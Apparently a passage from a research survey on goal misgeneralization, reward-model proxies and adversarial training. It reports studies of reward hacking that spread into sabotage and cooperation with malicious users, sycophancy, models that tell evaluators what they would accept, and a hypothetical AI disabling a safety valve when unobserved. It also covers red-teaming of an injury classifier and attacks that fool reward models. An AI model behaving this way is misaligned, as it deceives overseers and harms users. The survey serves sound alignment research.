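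The mouse loses little reward by pursuing the proxy goal, which may also contribute to the failure. But this can't be the main cause, because ACCEL with the oracle generalized correctly in the same environment at every positive share. With a discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that opens three chests at steps 70, 90 and 110 instead of 20, 40 and 60 loses only about 5% of its return. Larger losses occur mainly when the mouse runs out of time, since an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

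Comparing the share of counterexamples among generated levels with their share among the levels used for training would reveal the failure. Once the mouse has mastered ordinary levels, the share should be clearly higher among the training levels. If it isn't, and the generator is producing counterexamples, the regret estimates are probably wrong. The researchers found this increase in every case except max-latest in Keys and Chests.

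Designers can check the estimator without knowing the proxy. They can have a person, a planning program or a separately trained agent attempt a sample of levels with low estimated regret. If any of these does much better on a level than the agent ever has, the estimator has underestimated the regret there. The sample has to include levels that the buffer rejected, since the most serious errors may be among them.

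### Learning that stalls on irreducible regret

Regret-based search can choose the wrong levels even when its regret estimates are perfect. In three experiments with ten seeds each, Beukman and colleagues gave robust prioritized level replay the exact regret of every level. In some levels of each experiment, the agent could not see information it needed, so no amount of training could remove its regret there.

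One experiment used the T-shaped mazes from the previous section, where the agent can't see which arm leads to the goal. Replay trained the agent almost entirely on T-mazes, and the agent did poorly in ordinary test mazes. In another experiment, the adversary could blank out everything the agent observed. Nearly all the training was again on levels where the agent could hardly improve, but it still learned to solve many ordinary test mazes. Training on such levels therefore does not always prevent an agent from learning to solve others.

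The third experiment was a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. When the game showed the agent the correct lever, pulling it earned 1 and pulling any other earned −1. When the game hid the answer, both amounts were ten times as large. An agent guessing at random with the answer hidden can expect

$$\frac{1}{64}(10) + \frac{63}{64}(-10) \approx -9.7.$$

An agent that knew the answer could get a return of 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2. The adversary therefore kept choosing games with hidden answers, and the agent hardly ever practised pulling the lever it was shown. It did poorly even when the answer was visible, although its policy satisfied the minimax regret objective.

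ReMiDi, an algorithm that uses the staged training described in the previous section, removed most of this problem. It gives each stage its own replay buffer, which rejects levels that the agent can't tell apart from those in earlier buffers. ReMiDi performed as well as replay when the lever was hidden and perfectly when it was visible. It also solved more of the ordinary mazes in the other two experiments.

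ReMiDi requires knowledge of which sequences of observations each set of levels can produce. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their small environments, but they acknowledge that doing so may be impractical elsewhere. They suggest that a learned model could estimate it instead.

The cheese mazes avoid the problem because the mouse sees the whole grid. With a narrower view, levels with irreducible regret could displace counterexamples, as they did ordinary mazes. Max-latest would not prevent this. An agent that turns left or right at random in a T-maze sometimes earns 1 but averages 0, so its estimated regret also stays at 1.

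Designers can detect stalled learning by tracking regret on the adversary's levels and the share of training each kind of level receives. Regret that settles near zero is a good sign. If it settles well above zero while one kind of level takes up nearly all the training, the agent has probably stopped learning. A falling or stagnant score on a separate set of ordinary levels would support this conclusion.

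### An adversary that favoured one agent

PAIRED estimates regret by comparing the protagonist, the agent being trained, with a second agent, the antagonist. The estimate is meaningful only if both face the same task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes a robotics experiment where this went wrong. Dennis and colleagues had tried to use PAIRED with an adversary that changed the resistance of a robot's joint as it moved. The adversary appeared to apply stronger forces to the protagonist and make the task easier for the antagonist, and training did not work.

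This unequal treatment inflated the regret estimate, which the adversary was rewarded for increasing. Suppose the antagonist scores 0.9 under weak forces and the protagonist scores 0.2 under strong ones, giving an estimated regret of 0.7. If the protagonist would also score 0.9 under weak forces, and no agent could score above 0.2 under strong ones, the protagonist's true regret is zero in both conditions.

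The researchers never fully established how the adversary distinguished the agents. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the two may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current state showed which agent was in control. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognize. In the PAIRED mazes, by contrast, the adversary finished building each maze before either agent moved, and both agents played it.

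Designers could look for this exploit by recording the forces applied to each agent. A consistent difference suggests the exploit but doesn't prove it, because agents that move differently may need different forces. A stronger test is to replay the forces from one agent's episode on the other agent. If the gap between their scores mostly disappears, it came from unequal treatment, not a difference in skill.

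### What newer methods change

Some recent methods replace the regret estimate altogether. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how much training on it changes the agent's policy. The algorithm makes a trial update on the level, measures the change and then discards the update. If $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the policy's parameters before and after the trial update, and $\eta$ is the size of the learning step, the score is

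$$S(\ell) = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\lVert \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} \rVert^2.$$

The formula assumes that training takes small, ordinary gradient steps. The improvement in a level is then approximately the slope of the training objective times the change in the parameters. An ordinary gradient step changes the parameters by $\eta$ times the slope, so the slope equals the change divided by $\eta$. Multiplying this by the change gives the score. Yuan and colleagues note that real training departs from these assumptions.

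On 12 human-designed mazes that the agents had not seen in training, the method's average solve rate over the middle half of the results, with ten seeds, was 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for the best competing method. In Craftax, a survival game with several floors and many kinds of enemy, the corresponding scores were 0.694 and 0.618, but their confidence intervals overlapped widely. Both tests measure how well the agent performs in unfamiliar levels, not whether it pursues the true goal or a proxy when the two conflict.

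For a mouse that always runs to the corner, PACE's score for a counterexample would probably depend on the critic. If the critic predicts a reward in the corner and none comes, the error changes the policy and the counterexample gets a high score, whereas max-latest would miss it. But if the critic has learned to predict no reward there, the trial update may be small, and PACE could miss the counterexample too.

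PACE would not necessarily avoid stalled learning either. A trial update in a T-maze with the goal on the left makes the agent more likely to turn left, which helps in that maze and hurts in its mirror image. Both mazes could keep high scores while their updates cancel each other out. PACE still draws its levels from a random generator, so it can't find a counterexample that the generator never produces.

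*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, to write both the environments and the policies as Python programs. In each round, the model proposes several modified versions of the latest environment, and the algorithm keeps the version where the current policies succeed least often. The model then writes new policies for that environment. The final agent picks at random among the policies from all rounds, with probabilities chosen to maximize its worst-case success rate across the environments. This keeps it from losing earlier skills as new environments are added.

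A program that writes code isn't limited to a fixed list of edits, so it might vary a feature that the designers never thought of. That could help with the hardest case for ACCEL, an unknown proxy tied to a feature that no edit changes. The policies are also readable code, so an instruction to go to the top-left corner might be visible. However, the environment designer minimizes success, which favours impossible tasks, instead of maximizing regret. In the maze experiments, Sygkounas and colleagues used handwritten checks for solvability, and they mention regret as a possible future improvement.

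COvolve is designed to produce increasingly difficult environments and prevent forgetting, and it is evaluated on mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated driving. A test of goal misgeneralization would need environments where a known proxy usually leads to success, and a count of how often the language model generates environments where it doesn't. PACE could be tested in the existing cheese mazes by replacing max-latest with PACE's own score and comparing the share of counterexamples each selects.

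## Getting the reward right on the new examples

The methods described so far work only if the reward in each counterexample favours the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this for their mazes but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases.

Reward errors are especially likely on the new examples because designers mostly check a reward function against common situations. If the function mistakenly rewards reaching the corner instead of the cheese, nobody will notice while the cheese is in the corner, since the right and wrong functions give the same behaviour the same score. Rewards learned from human judgements have a similar weakness, because the judges mostly see ordinary cases.

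### A reward that pays for the corner

Suppose a designer has only looked at mazes with the cheese in the top-left corner, and programs a reward of 1 for the first time the mouse enters that corner. The search for counterexamples then uses this reward to calculate regret. The table shows the result for two mice in a maze with the cheese elsewhere. Each mouse goes to one place and stays there.

| Mouse | Programmed reward | Measured regret | True regret |
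|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the corner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Measured regret is zero in every counterexample for the mouse that runs to the corner, so the search discards the levels that matter most. Designers who saw regret fall to zero would think training had succeeded, even though the minimax regret guarantee holds for the wrong goal.

Even a rare reward error can do harm, because a regret-maximizing adversary amplifies rare errors just as it amplifies rare counterexamples. Suppose the programmed reward is right in 99% of counterexamples, but a bug rewards the mouse for going to the corner in the other 1%. With a fixed mixture of levels, a mouse that always goes to the cheese loses little by ignoring the buggy ones. With the adversary, the buggy levels gradually fill the buffer, because they are the only ones with high measured regret once the mouse has mastered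 the rest. Designers can look for such bugs by inspecting the highest-ranked levels late in training, where they should be easy to find.

### How reward models acquire proxies

A designer can correct a faulty reward in a maze by editing a line of code. No simple program can score a written answer, so developers of language models usually train a reward model, which scores outputs in place of a human judge. People compare two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$, and the reward model learns a score $r$ that makes their choices probable:

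$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred} \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one response scores 2 points higher than the other, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred. Developers then train a language model to produce responses with high scores.

A reward model's score can depend on anything that predicts which response was preferred. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RRM* that if 80% of preferred responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. In their training set of 700,000 comparisons, about 60% of the preferred responses were longer.

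Reward models also favour agreement with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that public reward models often score agreeing with a user's misconception above correcting it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often reward models switch away from a correct answer when the user suggests a different one. On multiple-choice mathematics problems, the rate ranged from 25% to 87% across five models.

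### Swapping responses between prompts

Liu and colleagues remove proxies such as length by borrowing responses from other prompts. For example, if a prompt about cooking rice has one preferred and one rejected answer, they might add two answers about tax and two about Norway. These six answers form 15 pairs, including the original comparison. Eight of the new pairs contain one answer about rice, and that answer wins. The other six contain no answer about rice, so they count as ties.

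A long, neatly formatted answer about tax now loses to a short answer about rice, so length and formatting become much less useful for predicting the winner. Many of the new pairs are too easy to teach the model anything, so the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 from the correct label. Adding these to the original comparisons gave 2.4 million training examples.

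On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers also used each reward model to train a language model. The language model trained with the new reward model wrote responses averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for the other, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 52.5%, compared with 33.5%.

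In another test, they planted a proxy by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added the same phrase to some of a language model's responses and had each reward model pick the best response. The reward model trained with swapped responses was less likely than the ordinary one to choose a response with the phrase.

The labels on the new pairs are correct only if even a rejected answer is better than an off-topic one. If the prompt asks for help with a theft and the rejected answer provides it, the reward model learns to prefer that answer to an irrelevant one. Accuracy on safety questions still rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, so such cases apparently did little damage overall.

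Swapping also does little about proxies that depend on the prompt, such as flattery. An answer about tax neither confirms nor corrects a user's mistaken belief about rice, so these pairs provide hardly any evidence that flattery shouldn't be rewarded.

### Changing the quality of an answer

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes CROME, a method that trains reward models on edited answers. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy and relevance, and rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model then learns to prefer the better version. This can teach it to prefer a correction to a flattering mistake, provided the edits change the answer's accuracy.

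A more accurate answer may also be longer, so these pairs could reinforce a preference for length. To counter this, CROME places the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If their scores differ by $\Delta$, the training loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The loss is lowest, about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The method also discards generated pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks correctly with high confidence. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench for reward models that compare two answers directly and are built from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

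| Training method | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM (swapped responses) | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| CROME | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

CROME's average score was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's in all six combinations of base model and reward model type, but it did worse on difficult chat in three of them. It was also more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of altered input, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text, although its training had not targeted these alterations.

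Designers don't have to list the proxies in advance, but they must trust the language model that lists the attributes and writes the edits. If it mistakes a confident falsehood for an accurate answer, the reward model learns the same mistake. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open Gemma 3 27B model for this work reduced CROME's average to 85.2%, still above RRM's 82.5%.

### Searching for responses that fool the reward model

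Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use an adversary to find errors that nobody has anticipated. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and a second reward model $R_2$ scores poorly. When a response scores above the target's average for ordinary responses to that prompt, the adversary receives

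$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y),$$

where the researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. Other responses earn less. The researchers keep the responses with unusually large disagreement and pair each with an ordinary response that the target scores above average. They label the ordinary response as better, add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, and retrain the reward model from scratch. They then attack the new model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

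The adversary found crude errors in leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to responses with gibberish in the middle, and a third to responses without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs respectively. This reasonably supports labelling the pairs automatically, though about a fifth of the labels for the third model may have been wrong.

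Language models trained with the improved reward model kept getting better for two to three times as many steps before they began to exploit its errors. Their best performance was only slightly higher, and the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the main benefit was more stable training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, probably because the pairs were too similar. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

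Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary can miss errors that the reward models share. Suppose $\lambda = 10$ and a response full of gibberish scores 2 with the target and −1 with the second model. The adversary then receives a reward of 12. If both models give 2 to a flattering falsehood, the adversary receives −18, so it learns to avoid such responses. PAIRED has the same weakness when both of its agents learn the same proxy.

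*RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies six reward-model biases and has GPT-4o insert each into rejected responses while preserving their quality. Training on these examples made reward models more resistant to bias than training on the same amount of general preference data. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploitation from the reward model's internal representations. A model trained to exploit the scoring of code also became more sycophantic, and detectors trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. If this holds more widely, designers may not need separate counterexamples for every proxy.

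Reducing a reward model's reliance on a feature such as length can also go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which balancing length in the training data reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. Length is sometimes a sign of quality, so a reward model that ignores it completely will make mistakes.

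### Situations too dangerous to run

All these methods let a judge look at the actual response. That may be impossible when the behaviour could do serious harm. Suppose an AI system controls a chemical plant, and its designers want to know whether it would disable a safety valve to increase output if nobody was watching. Testing this in a real plant could cause an accident.

The designers might instead train a second model to predict what the system would do. A classifier would check the predicted sequence of actions, and training would penalize the system whenever it included disabling the valve. The designers could repeat this for thousands of dangerous situations without running any of them.

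The classifier evaluates only the prediction, so if the predictor wrongly shows the valve still working, the system receives no penalty, just as the mouse that ran to the corner had no measured regret. Repeating the process could make this worse, because training would reward any change that made the predictions look safe, whether or not the behaviour improved. To rely on the scheme, the designers would have to know that the predictor is accurate in situations where they can't check it.

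This objection is strong if the designers want a guarantee that the system will never disable the valve, but weaker if they only want to reduce the risk, since an imperfect predictor could still reveal many failures. The designers can also check its predictions against what happens in harmless situations, which should expose a predictor that is inaccurate even there. But a predictor that has learned to produce whatever the classifier accepts, rather than to predict accurately, could still pass every such test.

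### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the underlying problem, eliciting latent knowledge, in 2021. The problem is how to train a capable AI system to honestly report what it believes, including about facts that its developers can't observe. Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with a system that answers questions about the weather. The developers can check answers about temperature, rainfall and wind because they have measurements of these, but they have no measurement of sunshine, which makes it a latent variable. The system may be able to infer from the other measurements whether the sun was shining, but the developers can't directly reward it for answering correctly.

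The natural approach is to reward correct answers to questions that the developers can check and hope that the system answers the rest honestly too. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system considers most likely. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report makes an honest decision that isn't truthful.

A system could also learn to give whatever answer its evaluator would believe, which Friedl and colleagues call simulating the evaluation. Suppose human engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and all their labels are right. Predicting whether the code works and predicting what the engineers would say then earn the same reward. These predictions differ only when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineers to notice, which is when the model's knowledge would be most useful.

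### What the impossibility result proves

Friedl and colleagues derive their theorem on honesty from Lemma 1, the general result about ambiguous training environments from the first section. The lemma concerns a training objective $U$ and an unintended objective $\tilde U$ that have the same optimal policies throughout training, although pursuing $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$ in some situation outside training. If a training method could produce any agent that is optimal in training, it could produce one that pursues $\tilde U$.

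The proof uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for $U$ on every training distribution, so the method may produce it. But it performs very badly under $U$ on at least one distribution outside training.

To apply this to honesty, let $U$ reward the answer most likely to be true, and let $\tilde U$ reward the answer the evaluator would accept. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluation.

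Evaluator mistakes during training can make dishonesty certain rather than just possible. Suppose the evaluator is wrong about five questions in 100, in a way that the system can learn to predict. Honest answers earn 95 points, and simulating the evaluation earns 100. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions about the environment, every optimal agent is then dishonest. If the five errors are random, the system can't predict them, and honesty may still be the best policy. Consistent errors by human judges are therefore more dangerous than occasional random ones.

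The impossibility result is narrower than its name suggests. Friedl and colleagues treat a method as able to produce either of two agents if, as far as the developers know, it might produce either. Lemma 1 follows almost immediately from that assumption. An algorithm might still strongly favour honest systems in practice, but developers would need evidence of this. The theorem also covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

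Ambiguity is another strong condition, because a single correctly scored counterexample removes it. Engineers could create such a counterexample by planting a subtle fault in a piece of code. A reviewer would miss the fault, but the engineers could score the example correctly because they know the fault is there. Training on it would be adversarial training for honesty. The engineers and their planted faults together amount to a better evaluator, but the theorem applies again if there are faults that this evaluator would miss.

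Relaxing the remaining assumptions mostly makes the problem harder. Real training rarely finds perfectly optimal agents, and allowing for approximately optimal ones widens the range of agents that training might produce. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. If they don't, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

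### When nobody can score the situation

One option is to make the hidden fact observable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Better sensors in the chemical plant could reveal whether a valve really works, though some facts will always be unobservable.

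Designers can also admit that they don't know the right reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty. Suppose a designer can't tell whether the mouse should reach the cheese or the corner. Scoring the mouse by the lower of the two rewards would encourage it to visit both, though its route would be longer. This works only if the true goal is among the possibilities the designer has considered and a single policy can satisfy them all.

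The system could also ask an expert what to do in unfamiliar situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to 2024 work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that detect such situations and accept a penalty to ask for the best action. This could help when designers have no counterexamples to train on, because the agent gets the missing information when it needs it. If the penalty is 0.1 for asking and 1 for a wrong action, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%.

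But asking for help works only if the agent recognizes that it needs help. A maze with the cheese in the middle has the same walls, corners and cheese as the training mazes, and a mouse that has learned to ignore the cheese may not notice anything unusual. Designers could make the agent ask more readily, but it would then also interrupt the expert in many ordinary situations. The expert must also be available before the action causes harm and must know the right answer, so asking can't settle a question about something hidden from the expert too.

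## Counterexamples for language models

In a maze, designers can move the cheese and calculate the maximum reward a mouse could earn. Both steps are much harder for a language model, where the maze is replaced by a text or task, such as a question, a long conversation or a program to repair.

Random sampling works well enough for generating new mazes, but it would hardly ever produce a realistic request to a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. People or other language models therefore have to write the situations, and training omits any kind of situation that none of them comes up with. One option is to search for kinds of prompt instead of single prompts. For example, abstractive red-teaming, which the AI company Anthropic described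 in March 2026, searches for categories of user queries that reliably lead a model to violate its intended character.

The best return is also unknown. The oracle estimator could calculate it for routes to the cheese, but no program can calculate the highest score that a reply to a medical question could earn. Researchers therefore can't measure regret exactly, and mostly look for replies that score badly. This approach has the same weakness as an adversary that minimizes return, because a question that nobody could answer also produces low scores. The problem is smaller if the reward gives full marks for admitting ignorance, because an unanswerable question, unlike an unsolvable maze, then has a good reply.

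The likely proxies also differ, because developers train language models with human ratings, automatic tests and safety checks, and a model can learn to pursue any of these instead of the intended goal.

| Proxy goal | Situation where it fits the true goal | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The user is right and wants confirmation | The user is confident and wrong |
| Test scores | Only a working program passes the tests | A program can pass by returning the expected number |
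| The look of a safe answer | A burglar asks for help, and the model refuses | A programmer asks how to kill a frozen process |

### A conversation where pleasing and truth conflict

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) gives an example that is easy to turn into a counterexample. A user is writing a blog post about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease. The model has claimed that a 2020 trial found large gains in remission, but she can't find the trial. In the original, she asks for a plain answer. The conflict would be sharper if she said that the post was due in an hour and she badly wanted to keep the trial in it.

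The original has four criteria for a good reply. The reply should clearly retract the claim, avoid invented citations, summarize the evidence for Crohn's separately from the stronger evidence for ulcerative colitis, and make only claims a reader can check. In the table, each criterion is worth a quarter of a point. The replies, scores and approval ratings are invented.

| Reply | Reward for truthfulness | User's approval |
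|---|---|---|
| Confirms the trial and supplies a page number | 0 | 0.9 |
| Can't find the trial, but calls the evidence strong anyway | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Retracts the claim and suggests a cautious sentence with checkable sources | 1 | 0.4 |
| Declines to discuss medical treatments | 0.25 | 0.1 |

A common form of reinforcement learning samples several replies to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. When the reward is truthfulness, the average is 0.375. The honest reply scores 0.625 above that, so training makes it more likely and the other three less likely. When the reward is approval, the average is 0.5. The invented page number scores 0.4 above that and the honest reply 0.1 below, so training on the same conversation teaches the model to lie.

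If the trial existed, confirming it with a correct citation would satisfy both rewards, so designers couldn't use the conversation to tell the two goals apart. They still need some conversations in which the trial exists, because otherwise a model could earn the full reward by retracting whatever a user questions, which is another proxy. When the trial doesn't exist, the grader must know that.

### The injury experiment

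Ziegler, Nix and colleagues made an early attempt at adversarial training on a language task in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They tried to build a system that would continue stories without ever describing an injury. One model wrote possible continuations, and a classifier rejected any that seemed likely to involve someone getting hurt. Attackers had to find an injury that the classifier let through.

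Paid contractors did much of the searching for counterexamples. The researchers gave them a tool that displayed the classifier's score, highlighted the words that affected it most, and suggested substitutions and insertions to lower it. A contractor could keep editing a violent passage until the classifier accepted it, as long as someone in the story still got hurt. The researchers added the successful attacks to the training data and retrained the classifier.

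Before this training, contractors needed about 13 minutes with the tool and 20 without it to find a failure. Afterwards they needed 26 minutes with it and 44 without. The classifier did no worse on ordinary stories, and the researchers could set it to reject anything remotely doubtful without much harm to the quality of the continuations.

Search time is a sensible measure when nobody can calculate the worst case, but doubling it is a modest result for a system meant to be highly reliable. Someone with half an hour could still expect to find a failure. The tool still helped attackers after the training, cutting their search time by 41%, compared with 35% before it. The task was also favourable, because people can usually agree on whether a character has been hurt. It is far harder to judge whether a long piece of research or programming served the user's purpose.

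### Safety training confined to chat

Later work examined corrective examples that all came from one setting. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, though the coding tasks called for none of these behaviors.

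The reward was wrong at this stage, so the cheating was not goal misgeneralization. The next stage, safety training with ordinary chat-style prompts, is more relevant. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but continued to misbehave on agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes many steps on its own. This is conditional misalignment, misaligned behaviour that appears only when the input contains certain cues.

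This safety training could not distinguish "behave well" from "behave well in conversations", because both call for the same replies to every chat prompt. The same problem arose in the cheese maze when every piece of misplaced cheese lay near the corner. More varied safety training was one of three remedies that worked. The other two acted earlier. One was to prevent the cheating. The other was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, and the model then still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

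### Difficult conversations as 5% of training

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour can spread as bad behaviour does. They defined 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown), and 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one trait and one domain. The researchers steered it towards cases with competing values, factual uncertainty or a manipulative user, where neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be enough. Each conversation had its own grading criteria.

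They then trained two models with the same amount of reinforcement learning: a baseline on OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks, and a second model on that mixture with 5% replaced by the new conversations. On 53 separately constructed evaluations of safety, honesty and health advice, the second model did better on 44, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The second model also scored higher on science questions and software engineering.

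A control run shows that the choice of reward mattered. The researchers trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. On ten selected evaluations, this model showed no significant improvement over the baseline, while the model trained with the trait rewards improved significantly on seven. The turmeric example shows a possible reason for the difference.

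The improvements also carried over to other domains. A model whose special 5% consisted only of health conversations beat the baseline on 17 of 19 other evaluations, and 14 of these differences were significant. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This seems to conflict with MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that good behaviour in chat did not carry over to agentic tasks. But their model had learned to misbehave in coding environments before the safety training began, whereas OpenAI mixed its conversations into the main training from the start of the run. Timing might explain the difference, but no experiment has directly compared the two arrangements.

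Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real use of OpenAI's products, which makes it less likely that the gains came from the model recognizing that it was being tested. The model trained on traits did better on 14 of these 16. Its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37, so the larger figures probably overstate the improvement users would notice.

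The trained behaviour was harder to undo with instructions. When the researchers told each model to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.251 and the other model's by 0.119. Both models responded about equally when told to be a careful adviser. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the other model was more resistant to later training on harmful medical advice, but the comparison model had not yet had any of this reinforcement learning, so the standard mixture alone might have produced some of that resistance.

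### Were the scenarios adversarially placed?

Many of OpenAI's conversations probably qualify as counterexamples. The researchers designed them so that a merely agreeable or cautious reply would lose marks. On unseen conversations of the same kind, the baseline averaged 0.406, compared with 0.607 for the model trained on OpenAI's conversations. The baseline's low score could also come from a lack of knowledge, so it doesn't prove that the baseline was pursuing a proxy.

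Jagadeesh and colleagues chose the situations in advance from a list of concerns in the safety literature, as designers do when they write counterexamples by hand, and used them as a small fixed share of training. They do not describe searching for conversations where the model in training fails, or writing new ones in response to its failures, so the procedure was not an adversarial training loop. The result is therefore evidence for well-chosen counterexamples and correct rewards, but it provides little evidence on whether adding a search would help.

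In an adversarial version, the conversation writer would produce many candidates for each trait, the current model would answer them, and training would concentrate on the conversations where its answers scored lowest, after a check that a good reply exists. Comparing this with the fixed 5%, using the same amount of compute, would show how much the search contributes. The search might find weaknesses missing from the list of traits, or it might mostly find conversations with faulty grading criteria, since these also produce low scores.

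### Corrections from the model's own answers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent the training data. For each of ten failures, such as sycophancy and deception, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model, ran them, and saw the resulting scores on several benchmarks. The agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or text from any larger model. In 74% of the methods, they used answers that the small model had generated.

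A model can supply its own corrections if it behaves well in one context and badly in another. In a representative method against sycophancy, the model answers a question, and a template adds an objection from the user. The same model then writes two continuations under different instructions, one that keeps the original answer and one that gives in. Training uses direct preference optimization, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y_w$ the continuation that holds firm and $y_l$ the one that concedes. With $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before training, the loss is

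$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \beta=0.1.$$

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training triples the probability of holding firm and halves the probability of conceding, the loss falls to about 0.61. Training therefore pushes the model away from conceding as well as towards holding firm. But if the pairs always favour the first answer, the rule "never change your mind" fits them perfectly, and the model may reject valid corrections. To rule this out, the pairs would have to include some objections that are right.

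The training data for the best method against deception included such controls. The small model, Gemma-2-2B, often accepted a false version of a fact it had learned. In one kind of training example, the prompt asked for a continuation of a text claiming that Australia's capital was Sydney, and the target reply corrected the claim. A partner example replaced Sydney with Canberra, and the target reply accepted the claim and continued the text. Because the wording was otherwise identical, neither always contradicting nor always agreeing could fit both examples. Other examples contained harmless formatting instructions for the model to follow, which kept it from learning to ignore everything added to a prompt. With roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples, the method closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model's benchmark scores and perfect scores.

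The best human proposal for the same problem had a more adversarial element. Its designer sampled the model's answers to many questions that put it under pressure, and favoured answers that contradicted what the model had said under neutral conditions. This proposal scored lower overall, but the methods differed in too many ways to tell whether selecting failures helped.

Improvement on a known benchmark did not guarantee improvement on related ones. When the agents could see only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model processes), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another (−11.9%). Similarly, retraining in the distractor experiment helped mainly against distractors of the same kind. In the main runs, where the agents had to improve results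 on three to five benchmarks at once, the top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

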